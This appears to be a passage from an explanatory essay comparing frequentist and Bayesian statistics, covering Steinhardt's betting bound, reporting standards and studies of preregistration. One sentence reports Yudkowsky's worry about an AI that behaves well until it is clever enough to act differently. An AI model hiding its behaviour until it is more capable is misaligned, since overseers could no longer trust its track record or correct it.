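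The economists Stephen Ziliak and Deirdre McCloskey concluded that a severe test is a distraction unless it comes with a loss function, which states how bad each mistake would be. Mayo replied by asking whose losses should count, the drug company's or the patient's. A researcher who counted the expected profit from a patent would let a claim pass too easily. She accepts that losses matter when a person makes a decision. For example, a report that hormone therapy improves the skin is little use to a patient if it leaves out an increased risk of heart disease. But she thinks a sensible estimate of the losses depends on getting the science roughly right first.

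Mayo's separation works if scientists report how strong the evidence is and leave the decision to others, but they can't always do that. A regulator has to approve or refuse a drug, and researchers have to decide which findings to build on. Bayesians have the advantage that they can keep the probability separate from the consequences of error until the last step, but their probability depends on a prior. The argument from inductive risk therefore applies to both schools and does not favour either.

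### Who hides assumptions?

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt disputes a claim Bayesians often make, that frequentists hide their assumptions while a prior is open to view. Steinhardt counts all non-Bayesian methods as frequentist and argues that a typical one comes with an explicit assumption, that at least one model in a stated family is good, and an explicit guarantee, that the method's error will not exceed a stated amount. The Bayesian counterpart would be an assumption that the prior generated the data and a guarantee of doing at least as well as any other method. But this assumption is rarely true, and it is often hard to tell what a prior implies. Since Bayesian methods often work anyway, Steinhardt suspects that their success rests on some other, unstated assumption.

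His main example is online learning, in which a method makes a series of predictions and learns the outcome after each one. Imagine betting on horse races after hearing from N advisers. In every race, each adviser's bet leads to a loss between 0 (best) and 1 (worst). The bettor can follow a simple rule:

1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. Before each race, split the stake between the advisers' bets in proportion to their weights.
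3. After the race, multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that adviser's loss and η (eta) is a fixed learning rate.

Let L be the bettor's total loss after T races, and L* that of the best adviser. The weights add up to N at the start. In each race, the total shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous size, where ℓ is now the bettor's own loss. At the end, the total is still at least as large as the best adviser's weight, e^(−ηL*). Putting these facts together and taking logarithms gives

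L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T). Dividing by T then gives the bound on the average excess loss per race:

(L − L*)/T ≤ √(ln N / 2T)

With a billion advisers, ln N is 20.7, so after 1,000 races the bound is √(20.7/2,000), or about 0.10. If the best of the billion lost 0.30 per race on average, the bettor would lose at most about 0.40. After 100 races the bound is weaker, about 0.32. The bound holds however the races turn out, even if someone fixes them to hurt the bettor.

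The example shows that frequentist methods need not hide their assumptions, and the vitamin C analyses fit the same pattern:

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 17 pairs | The pairs are independent, and the researchers fixed their number in advance | It rejects a true null hypothesis at most 4.9% of the time |
| Posterior from a prior | The pairs are independent, and the prior matches how often such hypotheses are true | Hypotheses with a posterior of 21% are true 21% of the time |
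| Weighted advisers | Every loss lies between 0 and 1 | The average loss stays within √(ln N / 2T) of the best adviser's |

Bayesians still have a point about ordinary practice, since papers often report a p-value without stating either of its assumptions. The betting guarantee is only that the bettor will do nearly as well as the best adviser, so if all the advisers are bad, the bettor does badly too. Choosing the advisers also takes as much judgement as choosing a prior. And a scientist who wants to know whether vitamin C works is asking a different question from the one the guarantee addresses.

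Steinhardt's description of the Bayesian assumption is not quite fair to subjective Bayesians either, as he partly concedes in the essay. They treat the prior as a state of belief and need not assume that it generated anything. But without that assumption, they lose the guarantee in the second row of the table and keep only coherence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a prominent advocate of Bayesian reasoning, replied in the comments that Bayesianism is a background theory of knowledge, not a toolbox of algorithms, and that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. The betting rule offers some support for this view. If η is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability an adviser gave to what happened, the third step multiplies each weight by a likelihood, and the rule becomes Bayes' theorem with a flat prior over the advisers.

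Yudkowsky also doubted that such guarantees would cover an AI that had always behaved well until it became clever enough to behave differently. The betting bound holds even when the future is unlike the past, but it limits the average loss and assumes that no single loss exceeds 1. It offers little reassurance when one mistake could outweigh all the earlier successes.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an essay by another critic, answers the claim about explanations. It argues that almost any algorithm, even a bad one, can be given a Bayesian explanation, so having one is little reason to favor an algorithm. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line to data, does not match any prior whose probabilities add up to 1, although a very wide prior comes close. Statisticians justify it by proving properties of its errors. The essay argues that an ideal reasoner should approach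 the truth as data accumulate and give 95% intervals that are right about 95% of the time. Every coherent Bayesian expects to meet the second standard, even with a badly wrong prior. Comparing their intervals with known answers, as Berger did for the medical test, shows whether they do.

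## Reporting the analysis, and whether openness is enough

Berger could check his intervals because he had simulated the data and knew the right answers, but readers of a real study have only the report. The information they need from it depends partly on the school of statistics, because frequentists give priority to controlling errors and Bayesians to measuring the relative strength of evidence (*Statistical reform and the replication crisis*, 2018).

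| What the report should contain | Who needs it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The data or counts, with all exclusions | Both schools | Nobody can repeat the analysis under other assumptions |
| Every trial, outcome and analysis, including the disappointing ones | Both schools | Readers see only a favourable selection |
| The model and its assumptions | Both schools | Readers cannot judge whether the model suits the data |
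| The stopping rule and any planned looks | Frequentists, and Bayesians whose default prior depends on the design | The p-value for 13 wins and 4 losses could be 0.021 or 0.085 |
| The analyses the researchers would have run on different data | Frequentists | The p-value leaves out results that would also have led to a claim |
| The whole prior, with reasons | Bayesians | Readers cannot tell how much of the posterior came from the data |
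| Results under other priors | Bayesians | Readers cannot tell whether their own prior would change the conclusion |

The fifth item is the hardest to supply. In 2016 the American Statistical Association stated that readers of a p-value must at least know how many analyses the researchers conducted, and which ones. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016), Gelman replied that this is not enough. Suppose the vitamin C researchers run a single test, on women only, because the women's results look promising. They would have tested the men instead if the men's results had looked better. Their false positive rate is the same as if they had run both tests and reported the better one, although they can truthfully say they ran only one. Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

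Unpublished trials mislead frequentists and Bayesians equally. Suppose a company runs five vitamin C trials of 17 pairs each and publishes only the best. If vitamin C does nothing, there is a 22% chance that at least one trial has a p-value below 0.05. Any such trial also has a Bayes factor of at least 3.7 in favour of an effect. If vitamin C won 13 pairs in the published trial and 9 in each of the others, it won 49 of the 85 pairs. The p-value for all five trials together is 0.19, and the Bayes factor is 2.2 in favour of no effect.

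### Leaving the prior to the reader

Berger and Berry think that drawing a conclusion from data takes judgement, and that the reader should supply it rather than the investigator. Readers can use their own beliefs to reach a posterior, or borrow the investigator's opinion if they trust it. Berger and Berry illustrate this kind of reporting with a vitamin C trial, graphing the probability that the vitamin has no effect, starting from 50%. Readers choose the highest success rate they consider plausible and read off the corresponding probability.

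Yudkowsky would leave posteriors out of scientific papers, because an up-to-date posterior has to include the evidence from all earlier studies, which is more than a single paper should have to supply. He wants authors to publish likelihood ratios for the popular hypotheses and, above all, the raw data, so that anyone can calculate the likelihood of a hypothesis the authors never considered. *(Full) Excerpt of Excursion 4 Tour I* quotes a heading in which Gelman expresses the same wish, "Bayesians Want Everybody Else to be Non-Bayesian". He would rather not have to divide other people's priors out of their posteriors.

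Likelihoods from independent trials are easy to combine by multiplying them. In the drug example, 30 of 100 patients responded in the earlier trial and 12 of 20 in the new one. The product of the two likelihoods peaks at a response rate of 35%. Yudkowsky adds that a poor fit to the combined data can reveal a faulty experiment or one done under different conditions. If the true rate were 35% in both trials, the new trial would have had only a 2% chance of 12 or more responders. Readers should therefore ask how the trials differed before pooling them.

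A Bayes factor is less useful to other people than a likelihood, because it depends on the prior chosen by whoever calculated it. The published Bayes factor of 3.7 assumes that vitamin C could win at most 90% of pairs. A reader who thinks the limit is 60% should use a Bayes factor of 1.4, which can be calculated from the counts of 13 and 4 but not from the 3.7.

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt objects that there are too many hypotheses to report. For every hypothesis that fits the data, another fits equally well but makes the opposite predictions about future data. "Vitamin C wins 75% of pairs" has the same likelihood as "vitamin C won 75% of pairs until today and will lose 75% from tomorrow". Someone has to decide which hypotheses deserve attention, and the likelihoods don't determine which ones do. Reporting the likelihood of every hypothesis would amount to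 handing over all the data, which a frequentist can do too.

The objection matters little for the vitamin C trial, where a single curve covers every success rate. It matters more when the hypotheses leave a quantity unspecified. In the Michigan ECMO trial, all eleven babies on ECMO survived and the one baby on conventional treatment died. The likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that ECMO raises the survival rate by 20 percentage points, against the hypothesis that it makes no difference, depends on the survival rate under conventional treatment. If that rate is 20%, the ratio is (0.4/0.2)¹¹, or 2,048. If it is 70%, the ratio is (0.9/0.7)¹¹, or about 16. Reporting a single ratio would hide the assumed rate, and a regression model may contain dozens of such unknowns.

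Publishing the raw data would let readers make these choices themselves, but medical data can identify people. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British project on the genetics of common diseases, removed even summary results from its website after it became clear that they could reveal whether a particular person had a disease.

Readers who must act need more than a likelihood. In a comment on Gelman and Hennig's paper, the philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay separates what evidence the data provide from what to believe and what to do. Likelihoods answer only the first question. A doctor who will act only when 95% sure that vitamin C has an effect needs odds of 19 to 1. If the Bayes factor is 3.7, the doctor reaches those odds only by starting with odds of at least about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. An author can report this figure so that readers can ask whether they were that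 sure beforehand. A regulator must reach a single decision, which is why the FDA wants companies to justify one prior in the protocol.

A report can serve both kinds of reader if it gives the data or the likelihood first, and then at least one posterior with its prior. Reporting the data or likelihood separately from the posterior also protects readers from a biased author. Mayo discusses the American pollster Nate Silver, who said in 2013 that he favoured Bayesian statistics because journalists should be explicit about their biases. She imagines a journalist who believes that people exaggerate the risks of genetically modified food. If the journalist reports only a posterior, readers can't see whether the data alone indicate a risk. Mayo doubts that stating a complicated prior would help much, because most readers could not follow it.

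### Virtues instead of "objective" and "subjective"

Gelman and Hennig think that the words "objective" and "subjective" make reporting worse. Researchers who want to look objective hide their decisions, while researchers who accept the label "subjective" may feel no need to justify theirs. The authors propose replacing both words with seven virtues:

| Virtue | What it asks of researchers | Related to |
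|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Plan openly and state all assumptions, even those nobody can check | Objectivity |
| Consensus | Take account of existing knowledge and follow accepted rules where they are reasonable | Objectivity |
| Impartiality | Consider rival theories, look for biases and welcome criticism | Objectivity |
| Correspondence to observable reality | Connect the model to observations and say what would count against it | Objectivity |
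| Awareness of multiple perspectives | Accept that informed people may approach the problem differently | Subjectivity |
| Awareness of context dependence | State the aims of the analysis and the researcher's own position | Subjectivity |
| Investigation of stability | Find out whether the conclusion survives other assumptions and new data | Both |

One of their examples is a model of how a drug for vision problems works. The program that fitted the model kept trying parameter values that made no physical sense, because the data and the original priors did not rule them out. The team therefore chose more informative priors and wrote a note explaining each one. According to the note, patients' average visual acuity before treatment should be near 50, and the team was "pretty sure" that it lay between 40 and 60. For the ratio of two rates, the team took a central value from published research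 on the disease and allowed for it to be off by a factor of 1.6. For another parameter, the only reason given is "that's what we were given earlier".

Readers can criticise a prior when they have notes like these. The prior for visual acuity is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.2. It gives the range from 40 to 60 a probability of only about 69%, which is less than "pretty sure" suggests. Nobody could have noticed this from the posterior alone. Gelman and Hennig do not claim that their priors are good, and admit they had not yet thoroughly examined how much other reasonable priors would change the results.

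The Royal Statistical Society published the paper in 2017 with 53 comments. Most welcomed the list, but several commentators doubted it would change much. Stephen Stigler, a historian of statistics, thought the new words would prove as slippery as the old ones, and that the proposal moved the problem "to an unpaved section with unfamiliar potholes". Harry Crane, a statistician, expected researchers to try to appear virtuous, just as they now try to appear objective. Robert Winkler questioned whether the old words still cause much trouble. He searched 31 articles in a recent issue of a leading statistics journal and found only three that used either word, all in passing.

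Celeux, Jewson and colleagues (2017), in *Some discussions on the Read Paper “Beyond subjective and objective in statistics”*, raise practical objections. Christian Robert thinks that most people who use statistics cannot or would not spell out their choices, often because they are unaware of making them. Enforcing the list would require expert reviewers, whom journals outside statistics rarely use. Gilles Celeux points out that transparency takes a lot of work in complex Bayesian models, because seeing what the priors do requires detailed sensitivity analyses.

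Gelman and Hennig want researchers to revise priors and models when the data show them to be wrong. Marc Vandemeulebroecke of the drug company Novartis saw a conflict with trials meant to confirm that a drug works, whose rules require a fixed analysis. Gelman and Hennig reply that a fixed plan serves transparency and error control serves impartiality, and that they never meant their list of virtues as a requirement for publication. This answers the objection that the list is too rigid, but leaves reviewers with little guidance when two virtues conflict.

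Sprenger (2017), in *Comment on "Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics"*, supports the proposal but asks whether impartiality means putting evidence before values or balancing values against each other. He also argues that a prior describes how plausible each parameter value would be if the model were true, not what anyone actually believes, because hardly any statistician thinks the model is exactly true. A Bayesian report therefore has to defend the model as well as the prior. Readers who accept the prior for vitamin C's success rate can still reject the posterior if they doubt that the pairs are independent.

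### Does openness settle disagreements?

Sprenger expects openness about assumptions to improve science by inviting criticism, which he thinks leads to more balanced judgements. Mayo replies that researchers cannot make an inference objective just by announcing their choices. If leading experts state their priors and models openly and reach different conclusions, she expects a "battle of the experts", which the most persuasive or popular may win. She wants an agreed method for judging the choices that researchers disclose.

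For Mayo, that method is to calculate error probabilities. She cites the psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who proposed that authors add a 21-word statement to their papers saying that they report how they chose the sample size, along with all data exclusions, manipulations and measures. A frequentist can use this information to check whether the advertised error rate is correct. Mayo finds it unclear how it would help someone who does not use error probabilities.

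Her objection holds for stopping rules, which a subjective Bayesian can ignore, but it is weaker for selective reporting. A Bayesian who learns that a published trial was the best of five must use the probability that the best of five trials would look like this, which changes the likelihood. Bayesians can also judge each other's priors by repeating the analysis under alternatives or by scoring how well each prior predicted the data. These methods are less settled than frequentist error rates, and two competent Bayesians may still disagree about which alternatives to try.

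Error probabilities don't settle such disputes either. The 29 teams that analysed the soccer data described their methods to one another and still reached different conclusions. Openness did help the organisers find one mistake, which was adjusting for a player's current club.

Criticism also has little effect if nobody has to answer it. The statistician Mervyn Stone gave Gelman and Hennig the example of a formula for distributing money within Britain's National Health Service. He and colleagues had published detailed criticisms of the statistical tests behind it but had not brought about a consensus, and he asked what a checklist could have added. Gelman and Hennig agreed that honesty and transparency are not enough.

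### What preregistration has achieved

In a preregistration, researchers record their plan in a public registry before they collect or analyse the data. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Both are meant to prevent practices such as selective publication and trying several analyses without saying so. *Philosophy laden meta statistics* (2016) quotes the British doctor Ben Goldacre blaming such practices for the replication crisis.

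A public plan works only if somebody compares it with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the main measures of whether a treatment works, and added about five new outcomes per trial without declaring them. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

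Comparisons of registered and unregistered research have had mixed results. In *Preregistration in practice* (2024), van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power calculation made in advance. But they were just as likely to report positive results, and their effects were no smaller.

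Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 economics journals. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one is significant, and it leaves an excess of results just past the significance threshold. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to the distribution of results, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Gelman's argument about forking paths would lead us to expect this, since a registry entry that names only the outcome leaves most choices about the analysis open.

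The contrast is much greater for Registered Reports. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 psychology reports of this kind with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, but even among the others the figure was only about 50%.

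The 96% cannot be an honest success rate unless power was extremely high. If every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of results would be positive. If the Registered Reports had 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, 44% positive results would imply that about 52% of the hypotheses were true:

(0.44 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.52

A Bayesian could use this figure as a rough starting probability for similar hypotheses, based on the kind of record Fisher asked for. But the figure depends on the assumed power, and researchers may choose this format for ideas they doubt.

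None of these studies assigned researchers to a format at random, so careful researchers may be more likely to write detailed plans. Claims of preregistration also need checking. In 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a study by Protzko and colleagues that had credited rigorous practices, including preregistration, with making new findings in psychology highly replicable. One reason was that the article wrongly described all its analyses as preregistered. The authors accepted this error but disputed the journal's other criticisms.

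### Whether Bayesian analyses need it too

Yudkowsky regards Bayesian likelihoods as objective, yet he too has called for journals to accept papers before the experiment is run, with the statistics specified in advance. Preregistration can reveal unpublished trials and outcomes, whose omission distorts a likelihood as much as a p-value. It also limits the freedom to choose a model after seeing the data, which affects both Bayesian and frequentist analyses.

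A registered plan can also show that the analyst chose the prior before seeing the data. An analyst who has already seen vitamin C do better in 13 of 17 pairs could claim to have expected a success rate between 70% and 80%. A uniform prior over that range gives a Bayes factor of nearly 12, instead of 3.7 with the wider prior. A reader with the counts can recalculate using the wider prior, but the analyst can't present the result as a successful prediction if the registered plan contains a prior different from the one reported.

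Subjective Bayesians do not need a registered stopping rule to interpret the data, though Bayesians with default priors often do. A regulator may still want one, because a company that reports all its data honestly can choose a design that gives a useless treatment a better chance of approval. Suppose the regulator approves any treatment whose likelihood ratio, comparing a 75% win rate with no effect, reaches 20. If the company tests exactly 17 pairs, vitamin C needs at least 14 wins, which happens 0.6% of the time if it does nothing. If the company can stop as soon as the ratio reaches 20, and otherwise continue up to 32 pairs, the chance rises to 3.3%. The ratio would mean the same to a subjective Bayesian under either design, but the regulator would approve about five times as many useless treatments under the second.
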